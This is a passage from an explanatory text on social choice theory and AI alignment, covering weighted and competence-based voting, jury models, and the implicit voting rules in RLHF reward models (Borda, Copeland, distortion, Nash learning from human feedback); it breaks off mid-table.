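The mountains win again. The mountains, the coast and the first hotel have the same weighted scores as they would without the second hotel.

The proof that this works assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that voters are almost evenly divided between two nearly identical options, but real voters may not be. If, instead of a second hotel, the organisers add the same coastal trip at a slightly higher price, every member will prefer the cheaper version. The cheaper trip's weighted score then rises from 36 to 41, and it beats the mountains.

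*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result also depends on how the organisers measure similarity. If they place the city at 0.6 on the scale instead of 5/6, its weight rises to 0.45 and the coast's falls to 0.22. With only the original three holidays on offer, the coast then wins by 39.5 to 38, although no member has changed her ballot. Whoever sets the scale can therefore influence the winner, so it would be better for the club to agree on it before anyone votes.

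### Treating voters alike

Uniqueness weights resemble Pitis and Zhang's experience-based weights, since both make some pairwise comparisons count for more than others. Pitis and Zhang weight a voter's comparison between the coast and the city according to how well the voter knows those two places, while uniqueness weights depend on how many other options are like them and are the same for every voter.

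A rule that uses positions, predictions or similarity can therefore satisfy anonymity without anyone having to assess the voters. An election in which fairness requires equal votes could use such a rule, though the alternatives would no longer start on equal terms. In the example with the prediction, A wins if any twenty members vote for it, even though the other forty vote for B.

An incorrect experience count changes the weight of one ballot, and many such errors partly cancel out in a large group, but an incorrect prediction favours the same alternative however many people vote. With six thousand members and a threshold of two thousand, the worst-case ratio would still be 5.

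## When is it a mistake to give some voters more weight?

Suppose three reviewers on the prize panel each pick the better of two papers eight times in ten. If they judge independently and all choose A, the odds that A is better are 4³, or 64 to one. Now suppose they all read the same blog, whose writer is also right eight times in ten. Each reviewer repeats the blogger's opinion nine times in ten and otherwise judges for herself. She is still right eight times in ten, but when all three reviewers choose A, it is nearly always because the blogger chose A. The odds are then only 4.8 to one, compared with 4 to one for a single reviewer. On the log-odds scale, the three votes together should count as 1.14 independent votes.

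Individual records show how often each reviewer was wrong, but not whether the reviewers were wrong about the same claims. Experience counts don't show overlap either. If three reviewers check the same fifty claims, their counts add up to 150, but they have evidence from only fifty claims. This is why Pitis and Zhang had to assume that no two voters share an observation.

Weighting voters by accuracy can therefore do worse than giving them equal votes. Suppose the three reviewers always repeat the blogger, while four others judge independently and are each right seven times in ten.

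| How the panel counts votes | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| One vote for each reviewer | 84.2% |
| Log-odds weight for each reviewer | 80.0% |
| Log-odds weights, with the three copiers counted as one reviewer | 86.3% |

With a separate weight for each reviewer, the three who copied the blogger have a total weight of 4.16 and the other four have 3.39, so the blogger decides every prize. Equal votes let the four overrule the blogger when they all agree, but still count the copied opinion three times. If that opinion counts only once, any three of the four can overrule it. The remedy for shared errors is therefore to find out who copied whom.

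### Who talked to whom

Even knowing which voters are acquainted may not help. In *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*, Conitzer reviews one of his models, in which the probability of each vote is the product of two factors. One depends on which alternative is better, and the other depends only on how the voter tends to go along with her neighbours. The second factor is the same whichever alternative is better, so it cancels out, and the best rule ignores the network. But the rule needs each voter's accuracy apart from her neighbours' influence, which her voting record doesn't show.

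The network matters in his second model. Each pair of acquaintances has one conversation, which ends in favour of the better alternative with probability p. Every voter has an odd number of conversations and votes for the alternative that won most of them. The organisers see the votes and the network but not the conversations.

Conitzer gives an example with sixteen voters who have three conversations each, where p is the probability that a conversation favours the better alternative. Eight of the voters form two groups of four in which everyone talks to everyone else, and all eight vote for A. The other eight form a ring, in which each talks to the two people beside her and the one opposite, and they all vote for B. At p = 0.6, A is slightly more likely to be better, but at p = 0.9, B is. One set of eight voters must be wrong, which requires at least eight of their twelve conversations to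 have gone wrong. Exactly eight can go wrong in nine ways in the groups of four and in seven ways in the ring. When conversations rarely go wrong, more than eight errors are much less likely than exactly eight, so the groups of four are more likely to be wrong. The organisers therefore cannot use a fixed formula based on the network alone to decide whose votes should count for more.

To compare the alternatives, the organisers have to add up the probabilities of all the sets of conversations that fit the votes. Conitzer proved that this calculation is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems and probably harder than finding a Kemeny ranking. A faster method gives each conversation its log-odds weight and finds the most probable combination of a winner and a set of conversations, but that winner may differ from the one found by adding up the probabilities.

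In *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks*, Doucette, Tsang and colleagues object that conversations involving the same person are unlikely to be independent. They assume instead that acquaintances agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood, because true opinions usually have better arguments behind them. Their method therefore judges each alternative by how many people voted for it and how many pairs of acquaintances both voted for it. If the votes are tied, the alternative with more of these pairs wins. On simulated and real data, the method was more accurate than majority vote under certain conditions.

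This correction is the opposite of the one for the blogger's readers, since it treats agreement between acquaintances as extra evidence. Which correction is right depends on why the acquaintances agree. Where false opinions spread more easily than true ones, the method of Doucette and colleagues would favour the false ones.

A large electorate may need no correction for its social network. Procaccia and colleagues extended Conitzer's second model to more than two alternatives. Each conversation gives a noisy estimate of every alternative's quality, and each voter ranks the alternatives by a weighted average of the estimates she heard. As the electorate grows, rules that follow the pairwise majorities, such as Kemeny and Copeland, become almost certain to find the true ranking, even if the organisers know nothing about the network. This is because a voter with few acquaintances shares her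 errors with few people, while a voter with many has heard enough to be right almost every time. The proof assumes that nobody relies too heavily on one conversation. The Borda count has the same guarantee if every estimate is equally noisy, but it can fail if some alternatives are harder to judge than others.

The guarantee no longer holds if voters form their own opinions and then copy one another. Procaccia and colleagues describe a star-shaped network in which everyone adopts the original opinion of one central voter, while that voter listens to all of them. Nearly every ballot then repeats that one opinion, so any reasonable rule that treats voters alike will return it, whether or not it is correct. If the organiser knows the network, the best response in this case is to give all the weight to the central voter, whose final ballot draws on everyone's original opinion.

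### Claiming more experience than one has

Voters who know how the organisers set the weights may try to increase their own. Under Pitis and Zhang's rule for two alternatives, a reviewer who has checked two claims in each paper has a weight of 1. If she says she has checked fifty in each, her weight rises to 5. The square root in the formula limits the gain, because she has to inflate her counts 25 times to raise her weight five times, but a few reviewers who exaggerate greatly could still decide a close prize.

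In the simulations with wrong counts, the errors were random, so they helped and harmed every alternative about equally. But deliberate errors all favour the liars' choice, so adding voters doesn't cancel them out. A reviewer who only wants the soundest paper to win has no reason to lie, but she may still overestimate how much she has read.

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that research on manipulation has focused too narrowly on false ballots. People can also change who counts as a voter, how organisers measure voters' values, and how organisers combine the results. Baum's examples include loaded questions and gerrymandering. A count of each voter's experience is another measurement that people can distort.

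The organisers can reduce the problem by capping the counts and by using records that the voters don't write, such as a journal's log of the papers each reviewer has handled. A cap of 25 would have limited the exaggerator's weight to about 3.5. It also discards some information about reviewers who really did check more, but that loss seems acceptable when the counts are hard to verify.

### Voting against one's own information

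The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who want different outcomes. But voters who all want the right answer can also have a reason to misreport what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that need a unanimous vote to convict.

Suppose twelve jurors independently form impressions that are each right with probability 0.6. Guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, and the jurors consider a wrong conviction and a wrong acquittal equally bad. Conviction requires a unanimous vote, so a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven vote honestly, eleven impressions favor guilt and only hers favors innocence, so the odds of guilt are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. She should therefore vote to convict, since her vote matters only in this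 situation.

The other jurors can reason in the same way, and if everyone always voted to convict, the votes would contain no information. The model's solution is an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that no juror can improve on by changing her own vote alone. In the equilibrium for these twelve jurors, everyone who thinks the defendant guilty votes to convict, as do 83 per cent of those who think the defendant innocent. The jury then convicts 28 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 57 per cent of guilty ones. The odds of guilt after a unanimous conviction are about 1.6 to one in this equilibrium, compared with 1.5¹², or about 130 to one, if the jurors voted honestly.

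A larger jury doesn't help. In equilibrium, three jurors of the same accuracy would convict 21 per cent of innocent defendants. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove in general that requiring unanimity can make both kinds of error common, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

Jurors vote against their impressions to compensate for a rule that requires much more evidence than they think necessary. Badly chosen weights can have the same effect. But if a rule already picks the more probable answer from honest votes, a voter who wants that answer cannot improve the result by voting dishonestly. The log-odds rule picks the more probable answer when the accuracies it uses are correct and the voters' errors are independent.

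Real jurors also talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports tests with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

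### Leaving the decision to others

Voters who know they are poorly informed can reduce their own weight to zero by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that they may strictly prefer to abstain even when voting takes no time, effort or money.

Suppose an expert with accuracy 0.9 will vote, and a colleague with accuracy 0.6 is deciding whether to join her. A coin toss settles ties. The colleague can affect the result only by disagreeing with the expert, which replaces the expert's choice with a coin toss. The probability that the expert is right and the colleague is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The expert is therefore right six times as often as the colleague when they disagree, so the colleague should abstain even though she has a useful opinion.

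*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) extended the argument to large electorates in which everyone wants the better of two policies and knows how accurate her own opinion is, with accuracies ranging from one half to 1. In equilibrium, people with only moderate knowledge go on voting even when thousands of others are better informed. In simple examples, turnout in a large electorate is 50 to 60 per cent. A vote matters only when the result is within a vote of a tie, and a near tie suggests that the best-informed voters are not all on one side. A near tie is also some evidence that one's own opinion is mistaken, but this evidence stops getting stronger as the electorate grows, because a difference of one or two votes means little in a large electorate.

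McMurray proves that this level of turnout is also best for the group. Persuading the less informed voters to stay home would make decisions worse, even if some of them know less than average, because many weak opinions together can be more accurate than any expert. Compelling everyone to vote would also make decisions worse, because choosing to vote is itself a sign of knowledge.

Free abstention thus provides some of the benefit of competence weights without anyone having to assign them. But votes count the same whether the voter is right 70 or 95 per cent of the time. The benefit also depends on people judging their own knowledge well. McMurray cites laboratory studies in which voters considered when their votes would matter, and another in which voters failed to do so in a very simple setting.

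In *The Dark Side of the Vote*, Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2012) tested what happens when voters are wrong without knowing it. Participants voted between a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, and had a common interest in choosing the correct one. Most participants got the easy problems right and the hard ones wrong. Each could reasonably trust her own judgment, because the average participant was right on the average problem.

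When most participants were biased towards the wrong solution, group choices made by voting were 8 per cent less efficient than the choices of individuals acting alone. Some groups also learned how an earlier group had split its votes on the same problem. This information helped on the easy problems but reduced efficiency by 24 per cent on the hard ones, compared with voting without it. A rule that gave more weight to popular opinions would encourage the same mistake.

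Other groups learned only what share of an earlier group had answered correctly. In theory, someone who learns that most people got a problem wrong should suspect that she did too and switch her answer. The information had no clear effect, although participants who scored higher on a measure of cognitive ability used it slightly better. Accurate information about errors doesn't help voters who fail to apply it to themselves, which is an argument for having the voting rule apply it. Morton and colleagues quote Condorcet's view that a voter who is right less than half the time must be prejudiced. The log-odds rule would give such a voter a negative weight and count her vote in reverse.

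### Differences of value that look like errors

Counting a vote in reverse can be right when the question has a correct answer. If a voter choosing between two cities picks the wrong one eight times in ten, the opposite of her answer is right eight times in ten. But organisers without an answer key might judge accuracy by agreement with the majority, and may then reverse votes that contain no mistake.

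Suppose the walking club does this with its last ten choices between a flat route and a hilly one. One member has bad knees and nearly always wants the flat route, while most of the others want hills, so she agreed with the majority only twice. The club records her accuracy as 0.2 and gives her a weight of

ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

Her vote for a flat route now counts as evidence for the hills, and counts more than a vote for the hills by a member with a recorded accuracy of 0.7, whose weight is 0.85. If the other members' weights are balanced, she can get a flat route only by voting against it. The formulas for short records also give her a negative weight. Adding one right and one wrong answer to her record gives −1.10, and subtracting one half from her agreement rate gives −0.3.

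The club cannot discover its mistake from the votes alone. The member who usually votes against the others may want what they want but misjudge which route offers it in 80 per cent of votes, or she may want the opposite and judge the routes correctly 80 per cent of the time. Either way, she votes for the route that suits the others with probability 0.2, so any set of ballots is as probable under one explanation as under the other. A thousand more votes would give a more precise estimate of that probability but would not help the club choose between the explanations. With only ten votes, even the estimate of 0.2 is uncertain, since a member who tossed a coin each time would have about a one in eighteen chance of agreeing with the majority at most twice.

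The club could also collect other data to distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. It could ask members how steep each route is and check their answers against a map. If the member with bad knees gets nine out of ten right, poor judgment probably doesn't explain her votes. The club could also show everyone the map and hold the vote again, which should reduce factual errors but leave differences in taste. But an unchanged vote doesn't prove that a member has different values, because the experiment by Morton and colleagues shows that people can keep a mistaken belief even after receiving information that should correct it.

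The pattern of disagreement is weaker evidence. This member's disagreements all concern hills, whereas careless mistakes would be scattered across many kinds of question. But a false belief, such as thinking the hill paths are always icy, would produce the same pattern.

In politics, both explanations usually apply. McMurray argues that disagreement about facts explains more than people tend to assume, because nearly everyone favours peace, economic stability and less crime, and people would hardly campaign and debate so much unless they expected others to agree with them once informed. This is a fair point about why people argue, but people who share the same aims can still rank them differently, and more information need not change their rankings.

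Setting every negative weight to zero would stop the club from reversing anyone's vote, but the member with bad knees would still have no say. It would be better to separate two questions. Experienced walkers could have more weight in estimating how steep a route is, while everyone has one vote on how steep a route the club should take.

### Knowing more and having authority

Some philosophers have proposed weighting votes in government elections by competence. Jason Brennan defends the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016) by analogy with juries. A defendant would have good grounds to reject the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or did not understand it. An electorate also imposes its decisions on people who did not consent to them, so Brennan argues that citizens have a right to have those decisions made competently. He calls a system that distributes political power by knowledge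 an *epistocracy*. It could give extra votes to people who pass a test, or allow only those people to vote. Another version gives everyone a vote but also collects test scores and demographic details, and uses them to estimate how the public would have voted if fully informed.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues against rule by the knowledgeable on the grounds that being right about what to do doesn't give someone the authority to make others do it. A member of a walking club may know the best route without having any right to choose it for the others. Estlund holds that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably reject any particular list of who is wise enough to rule. Accuracy still matters in his theory, where part of democracy's authority comes from its tendency to make better decisions than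 a random procedure would.

Estlund also objects that the people who pass a test may share biases that the test cannot detect, and that these biases may do more harm than their knowledge does good. Suppose that 24 of the club's 60 members are experienced walkers and get two votes each. They know the routes better, but they are also fitter, and they all want hard walks. The other 36 members want easy walks, but they lose by 48 votes to 36. The weights were meant to improve the club's judgment, but they let a minority decide a matter of taste.

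Brennan's estimate of the informed public's vote is his best answer to this objection. It would use the votes of the informed members of each demographic group to predict how the rest of that group would vote if they knew more, so a group with low test scores would not lose influence. The prediction assumes that the informed and uninformed members of a group want the same things, which we cannot verify from the votes. Somebody must also choose the test questions and demographic categories, and a government would have an obvious interest in that choice.

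McMurray's results weaken the case for excluding people who fail a test, because in his model many below-average voters still improve the decision. But the model leaves out voters who are confidently wrong, the group that worries Brennan most.

Pitis and Zhang accept that their approach may not suit national elections. They have in mind settings such as academic review and corporate governance, where unequal voting power is already common. It probably also matters that reviewers and shareholders choose to take part and can leave if they dislike the weights, which is much harder for citizens.

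Anyone who uses weights must first decide who sets them. Baum points out that people who design a system for combining values have to choose whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and that they can't base these choices on society's combined values without arguing in a circle. Competence weights have the same problem, because a weighted vote on the weights would need weights of its own. The walking club could avoid the circle by giving each member one vote on whether to use weights, but it would then be starting from equality.

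## Which voting rule is built into training on human feedback?

Developers who train an AI system on many people's judgments have to combine those judgments, so they use a voting rule whether or not they think of it as one. The standard way to train language models on such judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers show people, called labellers, a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every response a score, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

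Most reward models use a noise model named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If responses y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a labeller prefers y with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent with a lead of 1. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. In practice, developers do this by minimising a *loss*, the sum of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

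This is maximum likelihood estimation, so it treats labellers as fallible judges of one true quality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) object in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that labellers can also disagree because they have different values. The fitted scores are then a compromise between those values, and we can ask which voting rule produced it.

### Rewards in Borda order

Suppose that developers have unlimited answers for one prompt, compare every pair of responses equally often and let each response have any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. As r(y) rises, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

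Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)],

where the sum runs over all the other responses z. At the minimum this rate is zero, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of people. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y were also compared with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof requires the best-fitting rewards to be finite, which they aren't if some responses win every comparison with the rest. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

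If the sixty voters are labellers and A, B and C are responses, the fitted rewards are 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C. These rank the responses B>A>C, although 35 of the 60 labellers prefer C to A.

| Comparison | Share of the sixty | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55.0% | 43.9% |
| B over C | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| C over A | 58.3% | 47.2% |

The fitted rewards get two of the three majorities wrong. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and the best fit removes this cycle by lowering each of the three majority shares by 11 points. More data would not correct the errors. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can explain every individual's choices and still fail to explain the population's.

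Small differences in reward can have large effects on the trained model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k·r), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and k is larger when developers let the model move further from where it started. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B's probability rises to 40 per cent at k = 1 and 90 per cent at k = 10.

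When some responses appear in more comparisons than others, the reward follows a Borda score that gives those responses more weight, so near-duplicates can distort the reward.

Many developers first replace the labellers' answers on each pair with the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which counts majority wins. A step that may look like cleaning up noisy data can therefore change the winner. In Condorcet's example of 81 voters, the winner would change from B to A. In the sixty-voter profile, each alternative wins one contest and loses one, so all three rewards are equal and training leaves the model as it was.

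### When everyone's favourite scores lower

A real reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the response instead of learning a separate score for each one. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and fitting determines the weights.

Under the Borda count, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Ge and colleagues proved that a weighted sum can violate this condition. For example, suppose that responses differ only in detail and warmth. For three quarters of people, a point of detail is worth 1 and a point of warmth is worth 3. For the rest, a point of detail is worth −2 and a point of warmth is worth −1. Developers collect the same number of comparisons for each of three pairs of responses.

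| How the first response differs from the second | Share who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| 1 point more detail | 75% |
| 1 point more warmth | 75% |
| 0.1 points less detail, 0.05 points more warmth | 100% |

The first two pairs show that most people like detail and warmth, but not that these people care three times as much about warmth as about detail. The third pair contains evidence of this, but its responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. Ranking them correctly would require a weight on warmth more than twice the weight on detail, which would fit the first two pairs worse. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.84 and warmth 1.24, so in the third pair it scores the response that everyone prefers about 0.02 lower than the other.

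Ge and colleagues' proof covers a broad family of loss functions and holds even when everyone ranks all the responses. They also show that a weighted sum based only on the direction of each majority can't always respect unanimous preferences. Their remedy builds a ranking from the top. At each step, it adds the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

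Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and large groups of labellers rarely agree completely. Many reward models also learn their features during training, which makes them more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features. But according to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted sums that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does. The example suggests that the preferences most at risk are small ones that many people share, since ignoring them worsens the fit only slightly.

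### How much welfare the comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss of welfare when labellers have different preferences. In their model, each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to z with probability

σ(β(u(y) − u(z))).

The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 does so 62 per cent of the time. This inconsistency is useful because it makes a population's weak preferences distinguishable from its strong ones. Distortion in this model therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of responses, whereas it does when voters always report their true order.

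But some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that β = 5 and that 9.2 per cent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.04. When A is compared with another response, nearly all of the first group choose A and 55 per cent of the second group choose its rival, so A wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair of responses also splits evenly. If each person answers only one question, no rule can distinguish A from the other responses, even though A has an average utility of 0.092 and each of the others has 0.036. The minority resembles Cara in the walking club, who had far more at stake than the majority that outvoted her.

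Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

β/(4σ(β) − 2),

and that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this number.

| β | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Borda's true distortion may be lower than the limit, but for large β it is at least about β, or twice the lowest possible.

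RLHF can do much worse than the Borda count because it also keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose that β = 10 and that nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters. If nearly all the comparisons include C, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A. If the starting model also almost never produces C, training may not change it enough to do so. RLHF then moves the model towards B, although A's average utility is 500 times as high.

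This example is extreme, because C has to appear in the data about 21,000 times as often as A or B. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if developers may choose which responses to pair with each other. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the responses in the data and those that the starting model produces, and analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. If the mismatch causes the distortion, developers can reduce the danger by collecting comparisons of responses that their own model is likely to give.

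### Lotteries instead of scores

A rule that doesn't turn comparisons into scores can leave a cycle in place. One such rule uses a *maximal lottery*, which assigns a probability to each alternative. If we draw one alternative from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, the expected majority margin never favours the alternative from the other lottery.

In the sixty-voter profile, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 60 per cent, B with 25 and C with 15. Against B, for instance, A contributes an expected lead of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 votes and C an expected deficit of 0.15 × 24 = 3.6, so the lottery ties with B on average. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's large margin over C gives A the highest probability.

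This is a strange result if one alternative really is best. At p = 0.6 in the Mallows model, B had about an 83 per cent probability of being best, but the lottery picks it only a quarter of the time. The lottery is easier to defend as a compromise between different tastes, because no other lottery would win a vote against it on average. If one alternative beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it.

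*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. It uses comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then trains the model against versions of itself. The aim is a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other model equally close to the starting point. Language models already generate responses partly at random, so they can use a lottery without being changed.

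Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. The curve σ is steepest at zero, with a slope of ¼, and flattens as differences in utility grow. This limits how often people can prefer x to y:

share who prefer x − ½ ≤ β(¼U(x) − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The Nash model wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero when x is the Nash model and y is that best rival, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ) = β/(4σ(β) − 2). The Borda proof must apply this kind of inequality twice, so its limit is the square of this one. The Nash proof also works when the trained model must stay close to the starting model, because the rivals face the same restriction.

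The guarantee covers only average utility, so a model that satisfies it can still be bad for some people. Developers would need to know more about the labellers to prevent that.

### What a second answer reveals

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response won each comparison. Some datasets record whether the preference was strong, but most don't record who made each comparison, so nobody can tell how the same person judged other comparisons.

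In one hypothetical population, half the people want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, people are split the same way over warmth, and nobody cares about detail. Developers ask each person to choose between a detailed, warm response and a brief, cool one, and then between a detailed, cool response and a brief, warm one. Both questions split both populations evenly. We can tell the populations apart only by looking at each person's two choices together.

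| Population | Chose the detailed response twice | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over detail | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Divided over warmth | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid dividing people. A very detailed response has the same average utility in both populations, but it pleases half of the first and annoys the other half, while the second is indifferent.

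*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If utilities are weighted sums of known features, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how much utilities vary between people. Recovering the whole distribution of preferences takes either two comparisons per person, or one if each person also reports whether their preference is strong. Developers could then choose responses by their average utility minus a penalty for how much that utility varies between people.

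The claim about average utility seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who proved that one comparison per person may not be enough to identify the best response. The two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues put everyone's wishes on a common scale by giving each person's list of weights the same overall size, which rules out a small group with much more at stake than everyone else. Their method needs this common scale to recover what people want. They also assume that developers can compare responses that differ in any combination of features.

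How long people take to answer may reveal how much they care. In the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, a person gathers noisy impressions until they favour one option by a set amount, which happens sooner when the person's preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can be used to estimate a population's average preference even when labellers are anonymous and have different preferences. In the example with A at β = 5, the minority would choose A quickly, while the others would hesitate. Standard datasets don't yet include response times, though recording them would be easy. But response time also depends on reading speed, distraction and the length of the responses, and developers would have to separate these effects from strength of preference.

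### Following a random labeller

Records of who answered would also let developers see whom a trained model harms. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses between pairs of responses, again assuming that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They summarise the model's effect on everyone in one list of numbers, its *impact*, which measures how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver than random choices would. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply her weight on each feature by the impact on that feature and add up the results.

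They prove that RLHF has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following her answer, provided the questions asked in use are like those in training. The table of fitted rewards for the sixty voters illustrates this. A random voter would choose A over B 55 per cent of the time and A over C 41.7 per cent of the time. The fitted model would choose A over B 43.9 per cent of the time and A over C 52.8 per cent of the time. Both pairs add up to 96.7, so A is chosen equally often across the two comparisons.

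If labellers always choose the response they prefer and each answers the same share of every kind of question, the procedure is the random ballot, which, unlike the Borda count, is strategy-proof. Both descriptions of RLHF can be right because they apply to different uses of the rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses each response with its fitted probability, while strong training makes a model produce the highest-scoring response almost every time.

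Following a random labeller can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care greatly about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In those datasets, following a random labeller lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

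Some of the 2,387 people who compared language-model responses were worse off under RLHF than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true under random labellers and even under the choices that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a minimum level of welfare for each person. The best model that meets these minimums still maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Raising the minimums lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from accommodating a small number of people.

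These results are based on only fifteen features of each response, so they miss any harm those features don't capture. Setting a minimum for each person also requires an estimate of what each person wants, which developers can't make from anonymous, unlinked comparisons.

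## What can an AI system gain from knowing more about its principals?

Suppose the robot in Pitis and Zhang's example cooks for Dan, Ella and Fay, and can serve either pasta or fish that has been in the fridge for four days. On a common scale, pasta is worth 5 to each of them. The fish is worth 8 each to Dan and Ella and 4 to Fay if it is still good, and nothing to anyone if it isn't. Dan and Ella are 90 per cent sure it is good, so each expects 7.2 from the fish and ranks it first. Fay, who used to run a restaurant kitchen, ranks the pasta first.

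The fish wins by two votes to one, but Fay's ballot doesn't show how likely she thinks the fish is to be good, which is the most useful thing she knows. If she thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of being good, and the robot trusts her, the fish is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 in total, against 15 for the pasta. If she is as confident as the others, the fish is worth 18, and the robot should serve it even though she would enjoy the pasta more. She ranks the pasta first in both cases. Giving her ballot extra weight would therefore lead the robot to serve the right dinner in the first case but the wrong one in the second, because there it would only impose her taste.

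As with the walking club's routes, it is better to ask about facts and wishes separately. The robot should choose the dish x with the highest value of

Σ aᵢ Σ P(s|x) uᵢ(s),

where the first sum runs over people i and the second over outcomes s. P(s|x) is the probability of an outcome, a question of fact on which Fay's opinion should count for more. The worth of the outcome to person i, uᵢ(s), is also a fact, but one that she usually knows best herself. The weight aᵢ is a question of value, and experience in a kitchen doesn't entitle anyone to a larger one.

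### Teachers of unequal skill

Most research on reward learning from people of unequal skill assumes that they all want the same thing. The people who compare a system's outputs are called *teachers*, and each has her own β, which measures how reliable her choices are.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question as well as the teacher. They trained simulated robots with PEBBLE, a version of RLHF, on comparisons from four artificial teachers. Each teacher was most reliable about one kind of behaviour and less reliable about behaviour further from it. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

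| Teacher and comparisons | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
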